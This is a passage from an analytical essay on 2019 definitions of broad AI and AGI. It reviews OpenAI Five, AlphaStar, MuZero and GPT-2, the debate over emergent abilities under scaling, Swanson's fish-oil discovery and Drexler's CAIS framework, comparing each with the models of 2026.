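The middle stage also let IBM avoid arguments about minds. Cox had no doubt that people would eventually build machines as intelligent as themselves, but he did not think the field could do so yet. IBM had committed $240 million over ten years to his laboratory for nearer-term work.

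The podcast's host, Byron Reese, asked Cox whether broad AI was just narrow AI done "bigger and more expansively". Cox said no, and compared the AI of the day to climbing a mountain to reach the moon, which brings you closer but on the wrong path. A person who looks at a desk knows that it is probably wood, that wood is solid, and that a hand can't pass through it, and people don't learn this from thousands of labelled desks. Cox wanted to give AI this common sense with hybrid systems. Neural networks would turn messy images and speech into clean descriptions, and symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules of logic, would reason about those descriptions.

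Raghavan expected the move to broad AI to take decades, and Bekas placed it a few decades away. Yet Gil and Green wrote in November 2019 that "we are now entering the era of Broad AI". These statements are compatible if the era starts decades before the technology is complete, but then IBM's second stage would finish at about the time its third was supposed to begin.

Another problem with the scale is that it mixes abilities with qualities customers would like. A system could become multi-task and multi-domain without becoming explainable, and Gil's slide has no category for such a system.

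### General methods and general models

Broad AI in IBM's sense requires one system that does many tasks. Much of the generality that laboratories celebrated in 2019 was in their methods instead. A general method is a learning algorithm that engineers can train afresh for many tasks, even if each trained copy does only one. A general model is one trained system that does many tasks without retraining for each.

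Radford and colleagues expressed the difference in terms of probabilities. A system that learns a single task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. For a Go program, the input is the board and the output is a move. A system that does many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same input can call for different outputs. An English paragraph, for example, might need to be translated or summarised.

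With a general method, engineers choose a task before training and get a separate set of parameters for each task. A general model has one set of parameters, and users can choose the task after training.

A general method is still an achievement, because it saves engineers some of the new work on each problem. If it learned new tasks quickly and with few resources, it would come close to Wang and Goertzel's idea of AGI as a system with the potential to solve problems in any domain. Hassabis meant this kind of generality by "general algorithms". How close the methods of 2019 came to it depends on how much practice they needed for each new task and how much people still had to build by hand.

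### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities and can see only the areas near their own side's units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

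Five copies of one neural network, with about 159 million parameters, controlled the five heroes. The system learned by self-play, playing against its newest version in 80 per cent of games and older versions in the rest. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of Dota, or 250 years for each day of training. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate a little over three years.

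In April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, partly to find out whether unusual tactics would defeat it. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, which Berner and colleagues counted as wins because people often quit when they are losing. Excluding those games lowers it to 99.0 per cent.

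OpenAI Five won at a reduced version of Dota 2, which included 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The researchers also removed four items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written code, not the network, set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. At each step, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game all at once, instead of an image of the screen. A human player could find the same information, but would have to click around for some of it.

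The researchers also designed the reward by hand. The goal was to win, but they added smaller rewards and penalties for events during the game, such as collecting resources or losing a character. They chose these based on their familiarity with Dota and found them important for successful training.

Broadening the system within the game was difficult. Training slowed little when OpenAI went from 5 heroes to 18, and the company then spent several weeks training with up to 25. With the larger pool, the system reached roughly the 95th percentile of players but was not learning fast enough to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI did not have time to find out why, but its guesses included too small a network and too little training time for the new heroes.

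The researchers also had to deal with new versions of the game, one of which they adopted eight days before the match with OG. They developed a technique called surgery, which transfers the parameters of an old network to a new one without loss of skill, even if the new network has different inputs or a different size. They used it more than twenty times in ten months, and estimated that starting again after each major change would have taken 40 months. Afterwards they trained a new network from scratch on the final setup. This took two months, and the new network won over 98 per cent of its games against the one that had beaten OG. Transfer from one version of Dota to the next therefore saved a great deal of time, but the repeatedly altered network ended up weaker than a fresh one.

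OpenAI Five could play alongside human teammates, although in training every teammate had been a copy of the same network. This is a modest form of generalisation, since the game was still Dota.

The training method applied to more tasks than the model it produced, and OpenAI used the same system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block, entirely in simulation. Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. This covers many games, but little of the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter. Nobody has a simulator that could provide that much practice at running a restaurant, or a simple score for doing it well. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, argued in the same year that skill at a game does not show intelligence when a system can gain the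 skill through unlimited practice.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which two opponents each run an economy and can command hundreds of units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimated in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at every step. Players pick one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and rules.

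DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's networks to predict what people had done in a public collection of recorded games, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Imitation alone put them above 84 per cent of ranked players.

A system trained by plain self-play can go round in circles for ever. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where a system can learn to answer rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, and so on. DeepMind addressed this with a league of twelve agents. Three main agents, one for each StarCraft II race, tried to beat every agent in the league, while the other nine looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Training lasted 44 days. In a separate 14-day run, each agent got up to 200 years of play, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a survey of game-playing systems.

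The three finished agents played anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8 per cent of players with all three races. DeepMind simplified the game less than OpenAI had simplified Dota. AlphaStar played the full game, viewed the map through a camera as people do, and had a limit on how fast it could act. A professional player approved these conditions. But the agents played only a few dozen games per race, against opponents who did not know they were playing an AI, so the test did not show how they would fare against somebody who had studied them. Grzegorz Komincz, another professional, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

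DeepMind described its techniques as general-purpose and expected them to work in many other domains. This is fairly plausible, since neural networks, imitation and reinforcement learning all have wide uses. But the method depended heavily on human examples. In a simplified experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained an agent without any human data, and it reached a rating of 149. A player that never does anything scores 0, and the game's own "Very Easy" computer opponent scores 418. An agent trained with full use of human data reached 1,540. A company applying the method elsewhere would probably need many recorded expert decisions, which online games collect automatically but most workplaces don't.

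As a model, AlphaStar was very narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race, so no single network could play all of StarCraft II, let alone another game. The three also differed in strength, with the Protoss agent rated 6,275 on the official server and the Zerg agent 5,835.

### MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in November 2019, is arguably the most general method of the three. Its predecessor AlphaZero played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at a superhuman level, but the researchers had given it the rules, so it could work out exactly what position any move would lead to. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) withheld the rules from MuZero because most real problems come without a perfect simulator.

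MuZero learns its own substitute for the rules, in the form of three functions that the researchers train together. The first, *h*, turns what the system has observed, such as a Go board or the last few screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, *s*⁰. The second, *g*, takes a hidden state and a possible action *a*, and produces an expected reward *r* and the next hidden state:

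*rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)*

The third, *f*, takes a hidden state and produces two things, a set of probabilities *p* for which move to make and an estimate *v* of how well things will turn out:

*pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)*

To choose a move, MuZero applies *g* and *f* repeatedly to simulate sequences of actions, 800 per move in board games and 50 in video games. Training then adjusts all three functions so that their predictions better match the rewards that followed, the eventual result and the moves that the search selected. The hidden state only has to contain information that helps with these predictions, so it need not resemble a board.

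MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, and scored each one by comparison with human testers:

*(agent's score − random play) ÷ (human score − random play)*

In Breakout, random play scores 1.72 points, the human testers scored 30.47 and MuZero scored 864, which gives MuZero a normalised score of about 3,000 per cent. Its median normalised score over the 57 games was 2,041 per cent, a record at the time.

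MuZero did worse than the human testers in six of the games, which the median does not show. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, compared with 4,753 for the humans. That game gives its first points only after a long series of correct moves, so a system that learns from rewards has very little to learn from.

MuZero needed much less training than OpenAI Five. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, about ten and a half years of play at the console's normal speed. A version that reused its old games trained on only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and still reached a median score of 731 per cent.

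But DeepMind trained a new network for every game, so "MuZero" was sixty networks, three for board games and 57 for Atari. They shared a training method, but none could use what another had learned. Each Atari network took twelve hours to train. The Go network could not accept a chess position, because its input was a 19 by 19 board and it had no way to represent a bishop's move. People designed these formats by hand, using eight grids of numbers to describe a chess move and eleven for a shogi move. DeepMind also used different search settings for board games and Atari, and the method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

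### GPT-2

GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, had far less impressive results than the game-playing systems, but it was the first of the four that did not fit the description of narrow AI. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The training text came from about eight million web pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had an approval score of at least three. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters.

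Radford and colleagues reasoned that ordinary web pages contain many unintended examples of tasks such as translation. One page in their collection quotes a French phrase and then gives its meaning in English, so a model has to do a little translation to predict the English words. They suspected that a large model trained on enough varied text would learn many tasks this way, without labelled examples.

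They then tested the finished model without changing its parameters, an approach known as zero-shot. Because GPT-2 only continues text, they specified each task through the text they gave it. For a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. For translation, they wrote several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then a new English sentence and an equals sign.

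The scores below run from 0 to 100 and, apart from the last row, measure how closely the output matches text that people wrote.

| Task | GPT-2's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 55 | About 89 for humans |
| Summaries of news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article; 32.8 for the best trained system |
| English to French | 5 | Slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary |
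| French to English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without translated pairs |
| Factual questions, per cent correct | 4.1 | 30 to 50 for systems that look answers up |

Most of these results are poor. The summaries got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash, and barely beat sentences picked at random. GPT-2 did best at reading, where it matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. Even there, it seemed to use crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. The researchers judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice.

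The low scores still show real, if rudimentary, abilities. The summary score fell by 6.4 points without the "TL;DR:" hint, so the hint was changing what the model did. The French result surprised the researchers, who had deliberately removed pages in other languages and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the collection, roughly 500 times less than earlier systems had used. On factual questions, GPT-2 was right 63 per cent of the time on the one per cent of answers it was most confident in. These questions were also harder for people than one might expect. Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia, tried 100 of them and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count.

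Memorisation might have explained GPT-2's results, because the test material could already have been on the web. The researchers searched for runs of eight words that appeared both in the tests and in GPT-2's training text. For common language-modelling tests, the average overlap was 3.2 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent between those tests and their own official training sets. The researchers concluded that copying gave GPT-2 a consistent benefit, but one too small to account for the results.

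GPT-2 lacked each of the usual features of a narrow system, at least in part. One set of parameters did all the tasks in the table, with no training data specific to any of them, and setting it up for a new task meant adding a few words before the input. The user could therefore choose the task after training, which separates a general model from a general method. Radford and colleagues credit McCann and colleagues with an earlier system, from 2018, in which one network learned ten language tasks, but its developers had chosen the tasks in advance and assembled a dataset for each.

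GPT-2 could be called narrow because it only predicted text, but that one task covered many subjects. Predicting the next word of a French lesson, a football report and a legal notice requires different knowledge each time, and a system that did it perfectly would have to be able to translate. GPT-2 was still restricted to text and far below human level at nearly everything. It had some breadth, which the game-playing systems almost entirely lacked, but little of their skill. Its scores improved as the researchers made the model larger, which encouraged the belief that still larger models would become general.

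### What is still narrow in 2026

The leading models of 2026 build on GPT-2's approach. One trained model can write an essay, fix a program and answer questions about a photograph. It can also work as an agent, operating software over many steps towards a goal and adjusting to the results. Such a model is not limited to a single task or domain, and it can work with several kinds of data, as IBM's definition of broad AI required. Raghavan and Bekas had expected this to take decades, but it arrived within a few years.

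It also came by a route that Cox had thought unpromising. It did not rely mainly on his hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, although today's agents do write and run ordinary code when they need exact answers. IBM's *AI roadmap* now starts from foundation models, which it describes as large neural networks that learn without human labels. The other part of IBM's definition, "explainable", remains a weak point because researchers can explain only some of what goes on inside these models.

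Many AI systems are still narrow in the old sense. IBM gives the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than any scientist. AlphaFold cannot discuss the protein, but its users don't need that ability.

Businesses also have reasons to prefer specialized systems. In The Deep View's *AGI might have an efficiency problem*, Ruchir Puri of IBM advised companies not to "use general intelligence as a hammer", since they have particular tasks to solve and need domain knowledge to solve them. Companies can now usually adapt a general model to a specific task. In 2019 they had to build each specific model almost from nothing, which is why Raghavan's complaint about building one model per problem seems to be the opposite of Puri's advice.

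General models still have some of the limits of narrow systems. Developers still train them heavily on particular kinds of work, especially programming, so they are better at some tasks than others. People must also assemble instructions, tools and company documents by hand before a model can do a specific job.

The 2019 description fits 2026 models best in how they learn. AI100 named continual learning by a single system as one ability that would make AI more general. A model in 2026 can pick up an unfamiliar task from a page of instructions or a few examples, which no system in 2019 did well. But its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it begins each conversation without what it learned in the last one unless someone saves notes for it or trains it further.

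## The idea that general intelligence emerges from joining fields

When OpenAI announced the Microsoft investment in July 2019, it wrote that an AGI with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach "would be able to see connections across disciplines that no human could". The company hoped to use it on problems that span several fields. Microsoft made the same point in its press release, in nearly the same words.

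Nobody lives long enough to master more than a few fields, so people split large problems among specialists, who communicate slowly and sometimes not at all. A system that had mastered every relevant field might notice that a result in one answers a question in another.

Brockman gave a more personal example on 7 August 2019, when the journalist Karen Hao interviewed him and Sutskever. A friend of Brockman's had a rare disorder, and doctors kept sending the friend from one specialist to the next. Brockman thought AGI would bring the specialties together. Hao asked why this needed AGI and not just AI. Sutskever answered by describing a network of computers that would communicate with one another very fast.

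That doesn't settle Hao's question. A hospital could link separate programs for skin conditions, nerves and blood tests so that they exchanged results in a fraction of a second, but each would still be narrow. A single program that learned from the records of every specialty would join the fields that Brockman's friend needed, but it would be narrow too, since diagnosis is one kind of task. Some of the friend's trouble may also have come from waiting lists, or from records that weren't shared between clinics, which ordinary software could fix.

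The two founders also seem to have had different mechanisms in mind. Brockman's example requires one system that knows all the specialties, while Sutskever described many machines that talk to each other.

### Three claims under one word

People often sum up this idea by calling general intelligence "emergent", meaning that a whole system has an ability that nobody built into any of its parts, or that the ability appears without anyone training for it. The word is not in OpenAI's July announcement. Brockman used it that year in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Greg Brockman*, but about companies. He said that the people in a company pursue their own goals and somehow the company does "this emergent thing". "Emergent" is therefore a loose description of OpenAI's view, because it covers at least three claims.

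The insight claim is that one system that knows many fields will notice things that specialists miss. The scaling claim is that general ability appears as engineers make a neural network larger and train it with more data and computing power. The assembly claim is that general ability arises when many specialised parts work together.

Any of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, a network could become general through size alone and never have an original idea that spans two fields, and a collection of narrow programs could produce such ideas without being able to do most human work. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other two, although people often treat it as evidence for all three.

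### Fish oil and cold fingers

The classic example of a discovery made by joining fields is Don Swanson's in 1986, which involved no AI. Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a doctor. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006), he coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for published facts that nobody has connected because they are in fields whose researchers are unaware of one another.

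Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers tighten until the blood almost stops flowing. *EpiphaNet* and *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describe how he went about it:

1. He searched the medical literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and red blood cells that did not change shape easily. Their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, also tended to clump together.
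2. This suggested looking at what else affects those properties of blood. He searched for articles on them whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of these articles reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. It contains a fatty acid, EPA, that also reduces the clumping of platelets.
4. He put the two sets of findings together and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

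The two groups of researchers had not been reading or citing each other. One literature connects A (fish oil) with B (properties of blood), another connects B with C (Raynaud's), and no article connects A with C.

This kind of reasoning can easily go wrong. If thick blood were only a side effect of Raynaud's, thinning it would do nothing for the fingers. The hypothesis needed a clinical test, and *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes one with 32 patients. Each patient took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. The researchers tested the patients' fingers in water as cold as 10 °C and timed how long the blood kept flowing. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes.

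Fish oil helped only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, and not those whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease. In 5 of the 11 primary patients who took fish oil, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. The groups were so small that one or two patients could have changed the result, but the findings were consistent with Swanson's idea, at least for one form of the disease.

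Bekhuis lists other links he found, between magnesium and migraine and between the amino acid arginine and somatomedin C, a growth-related protein. She also lists his analysis of viruses as potential weapons. She writes that clinical researchers have independently confirmed much of his work.

The example supports part of OpenAI's claim. Valuable knowledge lies unnoticed between fields, and a reader who covers several can find it. Brockman had something similar in mind when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people would want an AGI to "go read the whole scientific literature" and think about cures for all diseases. But Swanson was one person without world-expert mastery of either field. He worked largely from article titles and found a connection that anybody could have seen but nobody had looked for.

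The harder problem is deciding which connections matter. Bekhuis mentions a medical vocabulary with more than a million concepts. For *n* concepts there are

*n(n − 1) ÷ 2*

possible pairs, which for a million comes to about 500 billion. Very many of these pairs will share some intermediate term, such as "blood pressure" or "inflammation", so a program can produce far more hypotheses than anyone could test.

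*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's and ranked the results by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, and it fell to 1,512th when the ranking used a statistical measure of how strongly terms go together. Magnesium did better on the migraine list but was still only 166th by the first method and 458th by the second. A laboratory that tested candidates in that order would have run out of money long before it reached fish oil.

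Swanson and a colleague, Neil Smalheiser, later wrote a program called Arrowsmith that automated part of the search. To keep the results manageable, people gave it a list of several thousand words to ignore and restricted it to categories such as "dietary factor". An expert then reviewed the connections the program had made and judged which were plausible and worth a trial.

This suggests a better answer to Hao than the one about the speed of communication. Narrow software can connect fields, but picking the few connections that deserve attention takes broad background knowledge, including practical facts, such as that fish oil is cheap and that patients will agree to swallow it. This is an argument only for breadth, and it doesn't show that the system must also be able to start a company or write a book.

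In May 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory in San Francisco, presented Robin, a group of language-model agents that search the scientific literature and analyse data. Robin proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with ripasudil, a drug that doctors already prescribed for glaucoma. People did the laboratory work, and the drug had the hoped-for effect on retinal cells. Robin chose a promising candidate out of many, which was the hard part for the older programs. But it connected more closely related subjects than Swanson did, because both conditions are eye diseases. An effect on cells is also weaker evidence than a trial with patients.

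The claim "that no human could" would be hard to test even with a much more impressive case, because people can generally see a connection once a system explains it. The claim is easier to test if it means connections that people had failed to make. Developers of these programs mostly checked whether their software could find Swanson's links again. Bekhuis proposes giving a program the literature up to a certain date and counting how many later discoveries it recovers. Testing today's language models this way would require excluding all later text from training, since recovering a discovery the model has already read about isn't prediction.

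### Bigger networks

The scaling claim was closer to OpenAI's daily work. In its July announcement, the company said that the platform it was developing with Microsoft "will scale to AGI". As evidence, it listed a large advance for every year since 2012: in vision, simple video games, machine translation, complex board games, speech synthesis, image generation, robotic control and, in 2019, writing text. OpenAI attributed the advances in these very different fields to the same approach, which combined deep neural networks (those with many layers) with growing amounts of computing power. Kahn reports that Altman told Nadella that "increasing the size of the largest models we can train" kept letting OpenAI solve seemingly impossible tasks.

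The best-known argument for relying on computing power, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), came out in March of that year. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is personally satisfying, but then progress levels off. Eventually somebody succeeds with a simpler method that uses far more computation.

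Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 through massive search. They said that "brute force" might have won this time but was not a general strategy. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in a 1970s competition, and neural networks later continued that shift. Vision researchers once looked for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks replaced those methods too.

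Sutton argues that researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, even though its cost falls exponentially. With a fixed amount of computation, human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it, which he identifies as search and learning, work better. He concludes that researchers should build systems "that can discover like we can" instead of building in what people have already discovered.

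This is a much weaker claim than saying that a large enough network becomes generally intelligent. Sutton's examples show general methods beating specialised ones at a single task, such as chess, Go or transcribing speech, and none of the winning programs could do the others' tasks. OpenAI's list of yearly advances has the same limitation, since it mostly describes one approach that produced separate narrow systems. Sutton also chose cases in which computation won and didn't look for counterexamples, so his essay doesn't show how often the lesson fails. Showing that a general method could produce a general model required other evidence, and in 2019 there was little apart from GPT-2, whose weak but varied abilities improved with size.

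Kahn found that few researchers outside OpenAI accepted the scaling claim. Some thought deep learning would have to work with other methods, such as logical rules. Others believed in deep learning but expected progress to come more from better algorithms than from size. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked whether the people at OpenAI had never heard of the law of diminishing returns. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who headed the start-up Robust AI, saw no evidence that larger networks would suddenly show human-like skills such as common sense or conceptual thinking, and said that to expect this was "to ascribe to deep learning the quality of magic".

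Two and a half years later, there was some evidence of sudden gains. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, models up to a certain size do no better than chance on a task, and larger ones do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, some kinds of programming, and translation from a handful of examples as emergent abilities.

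Wei and colleagues added that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. This both weakens and supports Marcus's case. Larger networks did acquire new skills, some of them abruptly, but if nobody can tell in advance which skills will come or when, the trend alone doesn't justify confidence that general intelligence will be among them.

#### Jumps and yardsticks

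In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergent abilities might be a mirage created by the choice of measurement. Suppose the answer to a task is ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the test accepts only a perfect answer, the model passes with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer |
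|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column can rise steadily as models grow, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A researcher who looks only at perfect answers sees an ability appear suddenly. With a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token, the improvement looks gradual and predictable.

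*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes the evidence for this reply. LaMDA, a family of Google models, had shown sudden gains on three tasks, but the signs of emergence disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues changed the measure. They also found that most of the measures in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, produced no emergent abilities. They then created artificial jumps in networks that process images, just by choosing how to score them.

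The survey argues that some tasks still show sudden jumps in scores after a change of measure, including arithmetic with remainders, questions about the periodic table, translation between French and English, and converting words into phonetic symbols. It also questions the threshold used by Schaeffer and colleagues, who required the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median difference between models. A lower threshold would presumably identify more cases.

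Another objection is that a smooth measure can reward something other than the ability. Du and colleagues raise it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), using the Brier score as an example. This was one of the measures that had made the jumps vanish. For a multiple-choice question, it adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the true value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

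Take questions with four options, where each option is right equally often. A model that always puts 100 per cent on the first option scores 0 on a quarter of the questions. On the rest it scores 1² + 1² = 2, because it is completely wrong about two options, the one it chose and the correct one. Its average is 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores

*(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75*

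on every question. The score has halved, yet neither model knows anything, since both give the same answer whatever the question. A curve that falls gently from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows a model learning to spread its bets. Du and colleagues count only improvement below 0.75 as improvement on the task, and they conclude that the jumps are real.

They also propose comparing models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its basic training, instead of by size. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that certain abilities appear once the loss drops below a particular threshold, even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. On this account, a small, well-trained model can have an ability that a larger, badly trained one lacks, and size matters because it is one way to lower the loss. The same review describes a more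 sceptical explanation by Lu and colleagues, who think the supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and the model's use of examples in its instructions.

Both sides of the measurement dispute accept that larger models can do things smaller ones can't, so the dispute matters less for AGI than it might seem. They disagree mainly about how predictable the gains are. A user who needs a correct sum has no use for one with 80 per cent of its digits right, so the right-hand column of the table is the one that matters in practice. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, OpenAI's bet in 2019 was more reasonable than the critics thought, because steady progress on the right measure could have given advance warning of new abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the leaps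 are.

The table is also relevant to Recht's remark. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the smooth measures follow a power law, so each doubling in scale reduces the error by the same proportion. If the error falls as scale to the power −0.1, for example, each doubling cuts it by about 7 per cent. Returns diminish because each further 7 per cent cut requires twice as large an increase in scale as the last. But a modest improvement can still matter a great deal. Raising accuracy on each token from 90 to 99 per cent increases the share of perfect answers from about one in three to nine in ten.

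Marcus was right in January 2020 that there was little evidence for the scaling claim, but his prediction has held up less well. GPT-2's successors have since become capable in so many subjects that it would be odd to deny them any common sense or grasp of concepts. This is strong evidence that scaling works, but it does not show that scaling was enough, since developers also relied on specialised training and tools. In one of the best-known jumps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improved sharply at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew.

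### Many specialised parts

Sutskever's network of computers is a version of the assembly claim, as is the comparison of AGI to a "hyper-effective company" that he and Brockman published in March 2019. Brockman went further in conversation with Fridman, calling the economy a "superhuman machine" that is optimising something and suggesting that in some ways a company has a will of its own.

An assembly can also do things that few of its members would choose, and if general ability can emerge from many parts, goals that nobody set can emerge too. Brockman and Sutskever mentioned damaging companies, including loggers that cut down rain forests and cigarette makers that get children smoking.

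The older AGI community had its own version of this idea, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. He argues that a mind needs several kinds of memory and several ways of learning, and that each of them alone soon has too many possibilities to search. General intelligence becomes practical when they work together, so that a logical reasoning process that stalls can, for instance, call on a pattern recognition process. In his view, combining them takes hard engineering, because someone has to design each part to share information in a form the others can use.

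Eric Drexler, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a looser assembly called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019. He defined a service as anything an AI system does for somebody, such as translating a text or recognising an image. As the number of services grows, the whole collection can do more and more of what people do, although no single system in it is an AGI. One of his slides in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) states that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", does the work of the "G" in AGI, for "general".

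Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that broad competence already comes from coordinating separate specialties. No single person in a modern corporation knows organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects at the same time because the subjects have little to do with one another, and managers coordinate the results. Drexler saw little benefit in merging the everyday work of such fields, even for a machine without human limits. He argued that a single system built to do everything would contain the same divisions, hidden inside it.

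Drexler assumed that most fields are only loosely connected, which is almost the opposite of OpenAI's view that the hardest problems would need several fields at once. Both can be right about different kinds of work. A company's chemists and accountants seldom need each other's knowledge, but blood specialists and Raynaud's specialists did, and for years neither group realised it. An assembly of services that sends each task to the right expert would not have found Swanson's link, because nobody had set the task of looking for it.

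Drexler also described how the sorting might work. Neural networks can represent almost anything as a vector, a list of numbers, such that similar things have similar lists. A system could store a vector for every service, make a vector *q* for each new task, and compare it with the vector *k* of every service:

*similarity = (q · k) ÷ (|q| |k|)*

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, a translation service could be (1, 0) and a legal service (0, 1). A request to translate a contract might be (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second, so the system could use mainly the translation service and consult the legal service as well. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler pictured the services as tiles covering a space of possible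 tasks, with gaps where nobody has developed a service yet.

A collection of narrow systems, however large, falls short of general intelligence because it fails at any job that none of them covers. To fill such gaps, Drexler proposed including a service that develops new services, and he wrote on his slides that automated service development "is general intelligence".

But then much of the generality comes from that one service and not from the joining. A system that can work out how to do any new job looks a lot like an AGI in Wang and Goertzel's sense. Drexler would answer that development also breaks down into separate tasks, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, testing it and monitoring the result, with people guiding the process. This is a good answer if each task is narrow, but interpreting an arbitrary human request probably isn't, because the request can be about anything.

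The comparison with companies has a similar weakness. Companies outperform individuals, but their employees are people, who can already learn new jobs and understand instructions on almost any subject. Companies are therefore evidence that general intelligences can combine into something more capable, but much weaker evidence that narrow systems can combine into something general. Faster communication, the advantage Sutskever described, would speed up either kind of group, but it would not make a group of narrow systems general.

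Drexler doubted that one system could ever cover the full range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. The scaling claim has proved more accurate on this point than he expected, as the general models of 2026 show, but his distinction between knowledge and tasks has held up well. He pointed out that a translation service might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still do nothing except translate. By the same reasoning, a system could make connections across every discipline and be useless for anything else.

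He also noticed that the line between one system and many is less clear than it seems. In 2017 researchers built a translation network with thousands of small, identical sub-networks, called experts, and a component that picked several for each fragment of a sentence. During training the experts specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them any.

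## Turning the definition into a test

The executives who described AGI in 2018 and 2019 did not explain how to check whether a machine was one. OpenAI needed a check more than the others did, because it had promised in its Charter to stop competing with a project close to AGI, and it could not keep that promise without a way to tell how close a project was. OpenAI and Microsoft did not agree until October 2025 that a panel of experts would check any claim to have reached AGI.

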